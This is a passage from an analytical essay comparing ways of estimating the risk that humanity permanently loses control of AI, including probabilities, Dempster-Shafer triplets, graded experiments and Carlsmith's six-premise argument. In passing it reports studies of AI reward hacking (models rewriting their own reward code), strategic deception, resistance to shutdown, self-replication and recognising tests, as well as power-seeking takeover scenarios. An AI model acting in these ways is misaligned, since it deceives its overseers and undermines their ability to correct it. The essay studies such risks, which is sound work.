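Bayesians can argue from the same comparison, because anyone who ranks the collider below the one-in-a-million machine has implied that its risk is under one in a million. Further comparisons, with one-in-a-billion or one-in-a-trillion machines, would narrow the range. Someone who could answer every such comparison would have given the collider a probability, or a range if they could answer only some. Yudkowsky's example therefore doesn't show that people can rank risks without implying anything numerical. It does show that a thoughtful person can get incompatible answers from two reasonable ways of asking himself the same question, which is good evidence that the resulting number would be unreliable.

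Yudkowsky's case for trusting the feeling instead is weaker. A baseball player has caught thousands of balls and seen the result of every attempt, but nobody has practiced judging permanent losses of control. There is therefore little reason to expect gut feelings about them to be better than invented numbers. Yudkowsky acknowledges that putting a feeling into numbers can expose inconsistencies. He also thinks that almost any real numerical basis is better than a vague feeling, because people are bad at statistics.

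### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They say a forecaster could defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory, or personal judgement, but that all three fail for existential risk from AI. Past cases fail because none is similar enough to provide a base rate (the reference-class problem).

A good enough theory can produce a probability without any past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a jewel is hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and a thief is smashing them to find it. Once Holmes understands the thief's plan, he can state the exact odds of catching him at a particular house. Forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain to match human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable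 than the physics behind asteroid forecasts. It also bears only on when such machines might arrive, not on whether people could control them.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In a forecasting tournament that ran for months in 2022, the median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor were struck more by the written reasons for the estimates than by this gap. They found the reasons no better informed than everyday speculation. One was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

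In 2024, they also thought there was little evidence that could change a forecaster's mind in either direction. The July break-in is evidence of that kind, though people can still disagree about its likelihood ratio.

A forecaster with no theory may still ask people to trust a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of accurate election forecasts would not convince anybody that aliens are about to land, because the two subjects have too little in common. They add that the usual scores barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion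 forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score.

Their conclusion from this that nobody could ever detect a habit of exaggerating small risks is too strong. The figure is so large because the score mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events. If 1% is right, the chance that none of them will happen is only about 5%, so if none did, that would suggest exaggeration. The example of the aliens is harder to answer, because a forecaster's record on 300 questions about storms and coups would show little about their skill with AI.

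Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high as well as unreliable. One reason is that people who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also blame the logarithmic score, which some forecasting sites use. It sets no upper limit on the penalty for giving a probability of 0 to something that then happens. Someone torn equally between one in a million and one in 100 does best on that score by reporting the average, about one in 200. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an incentive to inflate estimates, but to a Bayesian, one in 200 is the correct credence for a person with those doubts.

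### One per cent by default

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises longtermists for giving an unlikely claim a probability such as 1% without arguing for it. Longtermists hold that improving the far future should be one of humanity's main priorities. Thorstad does not object to numbers as such.

Many longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that existential risk is very high this century, perhaps 10% to 20%, but will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less and stay there for a million years or more. If so, preventing a catastrophe now would protect an enormous number of future lives. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that.

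The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell wrote that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. For example, a 1% chance of saving a trillion lives saves ten billion lives on average, which is more than saving a billion for certain. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic but asks what supports the 1% figure.

Thorstad's first worry is that anyone can name claims with huge stakes. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. Critics answered that some other god might punish believers instead. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, although it would matter a great deal if it came true.

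He adds that most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because they exclude one another. At most 100 incompatible futures can have a probability of 1% each, and people can describe far more than 100. The probability falls further when an argument needs several claims to be true. If it needs three, each with a 1% chance given the ones before it, the argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

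In the discussion under Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that his figures only illustrated how expected value works, and that he found the future of endless carols far less credible than the time of perils. More generally, he argued that people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset. Thorstad seems to assume that nobody will settle planets around other stars in the next two thousand years, and Chappell finds such confidence implausible. Neither can treat his own prior as the default and expect only the other to defend his. Chappell has also argued that refusing to give a risk any probability in practice means giving it zero.

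Chappell is right that no one can set the prior unchallenged, but that is not an argument for 1%. If the two sides start with different priors, the useful next step is to debate the reasons for them, as Thorstad also asks.

Thorstad's arithmetic weakens the loss-of-control claim less than it weakens the time of perils hypothesis. That hypothesis combines several specific claims about the next million years, all of which must be true. The loss-of-control claim covers every way in which people might permanently lose control by 2100, and the only alternative is that they don't. A detailed story about how a particular company's system takes over in 2041 should start with a very low probability, but the claim as a whole need not. A probability of 1% still needs an argument, as does one in a billion. Thorstad's objection concerns how much support a number needs before other people should accept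 it, so it supports none of the three conclusions about withholding numbers.

### What a government owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that applies only to public policy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy that explanation should not rest on disputed beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Much of the burden would fall on researchers and small companies, and a government could not justify it to them with a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

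This argument could succeed even if the forecasts were accurate. If a forecaster had an excellent but unexplained instinct for AI risk, citizens still couldn't check the grounds for a law based on it. A court would resist the juror's 80% for the same reason.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as useful for policy. Like Karnofsky, she prefers numbers to vague words such as "negligible" and wants people to be accountable for their forecasts. Others can then see who is repeatedly surprised by progress in AI and trust those people less. She thinks the exact value of P(doom) matters less to policymakers than the earlier events that would signal danger.

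Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, news outlets published confident articles on both sides. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The figures summarized scattered evidence that no single article brought together. But forecasters of AI catastrophe have no evidence as visible as the troops gathering at the border, and their question won't be answered within weeks.

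Another of her examples contains an error. She imagines someone who gives an AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Those numbers break the rules of probability. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the figure the person started with. To be consistent, the person could raise the chance to at most one in 10,000. The error supports Yudkowsky's warning about invented numbers, but it also supports Hickman, because nobody could have caught it if the person had moved from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely".

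Hickman shows that forecasts can inform policy discussions, but she does not answer the objection that a government needs reasons its citizens can examine. The disagreement is also limited, since Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a relevant record.

Aryeh Englander, who studies ways of estimating AI risk, raised a more serious difficulty in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. The lack of a reliable estimate does not show that the risk is low. Englander agreed that governments should prefer policies that work across a range of estimates, but added that the range should include high ones.

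Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they need not show that the risk is small. But this rule does not support their prediction that restrictions would make things worse. It is also less one-sided than it seems, because a government that lets a company build a dangerous factory imposes a risk on the neighbours, who can demand reasons too.

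Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, pointed out that even a reliable estimate would not tell a government how much a policy would lower the risk, which it needs to know when choosing one. For asteroids, a government can compare the chance of an impact if nobody acts with the chance after a deflection mission. For AI, it is hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. A single figure for P(doom) already includes somebody's guess about those efforts.

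Narayanan and Kapoor have since relied less on attacking the estimates. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this does not require drastic policies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the same institute, they call a policy extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification must be.

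Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They would pay experts to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids, and would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They expect limits on access to powerful models to help for only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon become as capable.

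None of this depends on whether anyone can estimate P(doom), so criticism of the argument about forecasts does little to weaken it. However, the 2026 essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, for instance to attack computer networks. Societies have recovered from such attacks before, but they could not recover from a permanent loss of control. Better-defended power grids and hospitals might make such a loss less likely by giving a rogue system fewer places to break into, though a government would still have to judge whether that was enough.

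## Measuring the evidence instead of the likelihood

Two proposals from 2026 would have analysts of AI risk report how strong the evidence is on each side, separately from how likely the event is. Lohn expresses the strength of the evidence in numbers, using Dempster-Shafer theory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence grades.

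### Randomness and ignorance

Someone who rolls an ordinary die knows what is on every face but not which face will come up. Lohn's die shows one star and two blanks but its other three faces are hidden, so rolling it involves ignorance as well as randomness.

The Belief of 1/6 in a star and its Plausibility of 4/6 follow from the visible faces alone, since at least one face has a star and at least two do not. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a person who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones will give a star a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces that are hidden. If the person saw the hidden faces too, all three numbers would be the same.

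Lohn thinks uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, though experiments can measure some of the randomness. In one study he cites, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure does not show how a real crisis would develop, or whether leaders would take a model's advice.

He writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1, where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C plus I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A murder witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard gives the triplet [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The 0.2 is ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

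Officials would not need the mathematics to use the idea. Lohn recommends that they keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

### Equal Belief, 250-fold apart

The answers could show that people disagree about something other than what they thought. The sceptical and concerned groups gave an AI catastrophe median probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with the same Belief:

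| Group | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

If these triplets were right, the groups would gain little by debating the case for catastrophe, since they already agree it is very weak. They would do better to discuss the case against it, which the sceptics find substantial and the concerned group finds almost nonexistent.

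Lohn made up the triplets to show what is mathematically possible, and nobody had asked the groups for theirs. He expects their Beliefs do differ, because the concerned group pointed to cases where a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

A single probability of 0.25 can also represent very different states of knowledge. An expert who gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and to find three-quarters of it reassuring, while one who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] claims to know almost nothing. To show this difference, a Bayesian would also have to estimate how far future evidence might move the probability. With a triplet, experts only have to assess the evidence they already have.

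### From a triplet back to a probability

The probabilities in the table come from a formula in one of Lohn's notes:

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

This formula gives 1/3 for the die and 0.25 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Leaving out ignorance amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. That may be reasonable for a die with half its faces showing, but for the second triplet it means applying a ratio from 0.4% of the evidence to the other 99.6%.

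Another option is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The same triplet then gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.50. For the two groups in the table, an equal split gives about 0.25 and 0.50, which shrinks the 250-fold gap to twofold. Lohn describes ignorance in his formula as in effect a prior of 0.5. But someone who starts at 0.5 and learns almost nothing should stay close to 0.5, and his formula moves them to 0.25.

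The formula fails when all the evidence is on one side. Lohn suggests that some experts who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], a modest case for catastrophe and no case against it. The formula turns this into a probability of 1. It also turns the testimony against Colonel Mustard into a probability of 1, although Lohn writes that the probability of guilt is above 80% and that there is no basis for saying how far above.

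A triplet therefore determines a probability only after someone decides how to treat the ignorance. The groups could still share a Belief and have different probabilities, but how much those probabilities differ depends on that decision.

### Two experts, many answers

Lohn then asks how to combine two independent experts, one 15% confident in catastrophe and the other 20%. Suppose that both claim to have no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The method multiplies each part of the first triplet by each part of the second:

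| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.2) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| **First expert: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule, from the statistician Arthur Dempster, discards the conflict and scales up the rest. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 divided by 0.71, or 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule, from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, counts the conflict as ignorance instead. That makes the combined triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

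Dempster's rule combines the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started from even odds and each then found separate evidence against catastrophe. If they both started at 10% and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate, the likelihood ratios would be about 1.6 and 2.25, and the combined probability would be about 28%. Dempster's rule gives 4.2% in both cases because the triplets do not include the experts' starting points. Few people would start at even odds for an AI catastrophe, so 4.2% may well be too low.

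Yager's rule has a different drawback. Neither expert reported any ignorance, but ignorance is 0.29 in the combined triplet. A reader who sees only that triplet cannot tell whether the experts lacked evidence or contradicted each other.

Lohn works through other ways to interpret the same two figures. An analyst could treat any lack of certainty in catastrophe as ignorance, or could judge the experts to be only 30% reliable and multiply their certainties by 0.3, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If both experts had read the same articles, their views would not be independent, and the analyst should look for a compromise between them. Logarithmic pooling does this by taking a kind of average.

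| How the analyst reads "15%" and "20%" | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
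| 30% reliable, and both used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Belief varies more than tenfold and Plausibility more than twentyfold, even though the experts' answers stay the same. Most of that variation comes from the analyst's guess about what the experts meant, which is a good reason to ask them Lohn's two extra questions.

### Zadeh's doctors and three prisoners

Critics of Dempster-Shafer theory have long objected to its results when sources conflict. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, Dempster's rule discards the others and treats the tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

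Much of the problem is that each doctor completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. If both were right, only the tumour is left. If each instead reserves 1% for ignorance and lowers their main diagnosis to 98%, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015. That result is sensible, but it is worrying that such a small change in the inputs makes so much difference.

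With only two possible outcomes, Dempster's rule cannot favor a third diagnosis in this way, but its result can still hide conflict between experts. If one expert holds [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another [0.01, 0.99, 0], the rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0]. The experts contradict each other almost completely, yet the combined triplet shows no ignorance, which is awkward for a method meant to make ignorance visible.

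Judea Pearl pointed out that Belief measures how likely it is that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. He argued that updating Beliefs by the theory's rules can produce results that are no basis for rational decisions.

A puzzle about three prisoners shows the problem. One of Anna, Ben and Carl will die in the morning, each with a chance of 1/3. Anna asks the guard to name one of the other two who will live, and he truthfully names Ben. If Anna is going to die, he could have named either man, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. Dempster's rule raises the Belief that Anna will die from 1/3 to 1/2, and it would have done the same if he had named Carl. Anna therefore knows before asking that her Belief will rise whatever she hears, and a Bayesian would say she should either raise it now or not at all.

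Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for Belief and Plausibility as a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl objected to what the theory does with the evidence afterwards, and Lohn concedes much of that objection. He calls the strange and varied results of the combination rules an important shortcoming, and he accepts that Belief and Plausibility may turn out less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He also thinks they might be more accurate, since it can be easier to judge whether a witness is reliable than whether the testimony is true. His main aim is clearer communication, and these objections weaken the case for that least if analysts report each expert's triplet separately instead of combining them.

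### Sets of probabilities

The sets of probabilities that fitted Pólya's view can also show ignorance if a person reports the lowest and highest probabilities in a set. The hidden faces of Lohn's die may have anything from no stars to three, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, which are also the Belief and Plausibility of a star.

The two methods give different results when evidence conflicts. For the experts who said 15% and 20%, a set can include both figures. Dempster's 0.042 lies outside that range, and Yager's interval from 0.03 to 0.32 is much wider. In the prisoners' puzzle, a set can include every habit the guard might have. If he always names Ben when he can, Anna's probability of dying is now 1/2. If he always names Carl when he can, he named Ben only because Carl will die, so Anna's probability is 0. The set therefore runs from 0 to 1/2, which describes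 Anna's position better than the single figure of 1/2 does.

Lohn considers a related method in which the analyst draws a curve showing how likely each possible probability is. He objects that the analyst must then choose a shape for the curve, such as a bell, that the evidence rarely justifies. A set of probabilities avoids this problem because it does not treat any member as more likely than the others.

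But sets of probabilities are not very useful for representing complete ignorance. A person who starts with every probability from 0 to 1 will still have all of them after a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, or of 3,000. To learn anything, they must first rule out the extremes, which for the loss-of-control claim means defending a lowest and a highest prior. Dempster-Shafer theory handles complete ignorance better, because a juror who starts with the triplet [0, 0, 1] moves straight to [0.8, 0, 0.2] after hearing the witness against Colonel Mustard.

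Both methods still need numerical inputs. Nobody can count what remains unknown about advanced AI the way one can count the hidden faces of a die. To set ignorance at 0.996 rather than 0.9, one would have to know what share of the relevant information is missing. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

### Grading the experiments

Uuk and colleagues avoid that problem by assessing published experiments and giving the results in words. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. They consider only systems that seek power and resist correction, and leave out cases in which people gradually hand over their decisions to AI. Their verdict therefore covers only part of the loss-of-control claim, and it isn't tied to a date.

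From published accounts of how such a loss could happen, they drew eight properties that an AI system might need. They then chose 19 studies of these properties, with a search that ended in August 2025. Some studies bear on several properties, which made 25 assessments in all. For each one, three of the authors scored three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the experiment measures the property it claims to measure. A model that answers questions about itself correctly may understand its situation, or may have memorised the answers.
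- Content validity is whether the experiment covers the whole property or only a part of it.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Each score is "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority of the three raters decides. Fixed rules then turn the three scores into a grade:

| Scores | Evidence for the property | Evidence against it |
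|---|---|---|
| At least two "reasonable", none "insufficient" | highly plausible | highly implausible |
| Mostly "caution", none "insufficient" | weakly plausible | weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | speculative | speculative |

Uuk and colleagues gave a modest grade, "weakly plausible", to a reward hacking experiment with a striking result. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not eliminate this behavior. But they did it less than 1% of the time, and ordinary training may never include such a series of tasks.

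A property gets a "highly" grade if at least one study earns it and none points the other way. It is "speculative" if every study is, or if the studies conflict in roughly equal numbers. The authors also worked out how stricter and more lenient raters might have graded each property:

| Property | Assessments | Grade | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (making and carrying out its own plans) | 3 | weakly plausible | speculative | highly plausible |
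| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | speculative | speculative | weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that looked right in training) | 1 | weakly plausible | speculative | weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | weakly plausible | speculative | weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it earns reward) | 2 | weakly plausible | speculative | weakly plausible |
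| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | weakly plausible | speculative | weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | weakly implausible | highly implausible | weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to get what it wants) | 7 | weakly plausible | weakly plausible | highly plausible |

Strategic deception is the only property that stays at least "weakly plausible" when raters are stricter. Situational awareness is the only one whose grade can change from "implausible" to "plausible". This analysis varies how harshly people score the studies but not the rules for combining the scores.

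The raters agreed unanimously on 60% of the 75 scores, and a majority agreed on all but one of the rest. These figures overstate the agreement, because nearly four-fifths of all individual ratings were "caution" and raters would often have matched by chance. One standard measure that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another, designed for lopsided ratings, was 0.67. The raters had also seen some of the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws, so their ratings were not fully independent.

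### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but they decline to combine the eight grades into an estimate. Nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact, and a system could have all eight without people losing control of it. The overall label only summarises the evidence: several properties are graded "weakly plausible" and none is graded higher.

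The label is somewhat generous even as a summary. The authors describe the properties as necessary for loss of control. If they are, evidence that one is missing is evidence against loss of control, at least for the systems tested. The label follows the highest grades, but a summary based on the lowest would have been "weakly implausible", the grade for situational awareness.

The grades also don't reflect how many studies point the same way. Four "weakly plausible" studies of strategic deception, with one against, get the same grade as a single study of goal misgeneralisation. By Bayes' theorem, four independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 16, while a single one would only double them. Uuk and colleagues can partly defend their grading because most of the deception studies gave the models strong hints or instructions, and if that flaw explains one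 of the results, it may explain the others too.

The grade "speculative" also covers two different situations. Autonomous replication gets that grade because one acceptable study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. A property whose only study was too flawed to interpret would get the same grade. Lohn's triplets would distinguish the two cases, perhaps as [0.3, 0.3, 0.4] for the first and [0, 0, 1] for the second.

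Readers may take "weakly" to mean that the danger is small. Uuk and colleagues warn against this because the grade measures the experiments, not the danger. Similarly, the evidence about many drugs in pregnancy stays weak whether or not they are harmful, because few trials include pregnant women. A full test of autonomous replication would mean giving a capable system a real chance to escape onto the internet, which responsible researchers will not do. Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties.

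None of the 25 assessments scored "reasonable" for external validity. Under the grading rules, this alone does not keep a grade low, because an assessment needs only two "reasonable" scores out of three. Seven assessments scored "reasonable" for construct validity, but six of them missed a "highly" grade because they covered too little of the property. Researchers could fix some of this safely, for instance by testing deception in many more kinds of task, but they could not safely do so for replication, because covering the whole property means letting the system attempt every step.

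Suppose artificial experiments would have led to a grade of "weakly plausible" about as often whether or not AI stays controllable. The grade then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's probability for the loss-of-control claim. The details of the studies may still change that probability, as may events outside the laboratory, such as the July break-in.

### Situational awareness since mid-2025

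The studies cover systems released up to mid-2025, so some of the grades may already be out of date. The grade for situational awareness depends heavily on one study, the only one of the 25 assessments to earn a "highly" grade. That study tested models on eleven challenges that required information about themselves and their surroundings, and the models failed most of the challenges.

Google DeepMind uses the same eleven challenges to check its own models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the model solved three of them in November 2025. Three months later, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Judging by their names, these concern limits on the model's output, the amount of text it can take in, and how often someone checks on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results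 on the other challenges were inconsistent, and it stayed below the company's alert level. In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches it needs further checks before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests one part of situational awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families.

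These results also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real-use records came from which AI system had produced the record, and they could only partly correct for this. Because they asked the models directly, their results show that the models can recognise tests when prompted, but not that they think about it unprompted. Uuk and colleagues had rated an earlier study of the same kind "speculative", partly because models may recognise published tests from their training data. The new benchmark also includes published tests, so that objection may still apply.

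The newer evidence weakens the case against situational awareness without settling the question. Setting aside the study with the eleven challenges as out of date would leave two "weakly implausible" studies and two "weakly plausible" ones, and the grade would become "speculative" under the paper's rules. Situational awareness would also affect the assessment of the other seven properties, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in real use. As models get better at recognising tests, a test that finds no problem becomes less reassuring.

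## How to judge an argument with many steps

Uuk and colleagues graded eight properties that a dangerous AI system might need, but they declined to combine the grades into one estimate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did combine the steps of his argument. He considered AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them carry those plans out. Carlsmith split the route from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

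| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems and afford to | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
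| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The first five premises alone give 5.4%, the figure closest to the loss-of-control claim, though it covers only power-seeking systems and only the period up to 2070.

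Carlsmith wrote that readers should hold these numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

### Multiplication and the weakest link

For three steps, the rule that Carlsmith used is

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ and }C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A\text{ and }B)$$

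The multiplication rule holds whether or not the steps are independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given. If someone judges each step on its own instead, the probability of the whole chain is much less certain. For six steps that each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It would be 0.8 if a single cause made them all true or all false, and 0 if the steps were related in such a way that at least one always failed. If the steps are independent, it is about 0.26.

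A person who has only ranked the steps cannot multiply them. Possibility theory, which Zadeh proposed in the 1970s, and ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s, offer another rule. In both, a person accepts a chain of claims exactly as firmly as the claim in it they accept least firmly. Both theories measure this firmness on a scale that does not follow the rules of probability.

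The premises about AI are more like untested links in a steel chain than tested ones. If someone has tested every link, the chain holds as much as its weakest link, however many links it has. But if each link has a one in five chance of a hidden flaw, a longer chain is more likely to break.

The table applies both rules to Carlsmith's chain and to three invented ones:

| Chain of six steps | Weakest step | Product |
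|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.4, five at 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Carlsmith's premises | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Six steps at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Six steps at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

Under the weakest-link rule, a chain with one doubtful step gets the same rating as a chain with six, although the first chain is more than 90 times as probable. The rule can also put chains in the wrong order. It rates a chain of six steps at 0.8 each above the chain with a single doubtful step, although the second chain is more probable. A conclusion that depends on six steps can be probably false even when each step is quite likely.

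Ranking theory partly avoids the problem because it also measures disbelief, which adds up along a chain. If a person disbelieves two steps, that counts against the conclusion more than if they disbelieve only one. This doesn't help with the six steps that each have a probability of 0.8, because the person believes all of them and has no disbelief to add.

The least probable step still sets an upper limit on the probability of the whole argument. Someone who gives Carlsmith's third premise a 1% chance can put the argument at 1% or less without considering the other five premises. The same reasoning works without numbers, because a conclusion that depends on a barely credible step is barely credible too.

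Pólya's patterns give the same upper limit, because the six premises taken together imply each one of them. For the same reason, proving a premise makes the whole chain more credible. With Carlsmith's figures, proof that such systems are possible and affordable to build would raise the probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.9%. But Pólya had no rule for conjunctions (claims that several things are all true), so someone who finds each of the six premises fairly credible cannot use his patterns to judge whether all six together are credible.

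### Steps that fail together

Multiplication gives the right answer only if people take the earlier steps as given, and Carlsmith warns that this is hard to imagine properly. His fifth premise, for example, assumes that AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, which suggests that governments in that world are not very good at stopping them. Someone who overlooks this might give the premise a low figure because governments today seem able to stop a rogue system. If correcting for this raised the figure from 40% to 70%, the final product would rise from 5.1% to 9%.

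Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

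Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. By destruction they mean extinction, near-extinction, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom, so their figures are not estimates of the loss-of-control claim either. They give the results for several imaginary people, each with their own view of how likely each story is if the ones before it fail:

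| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
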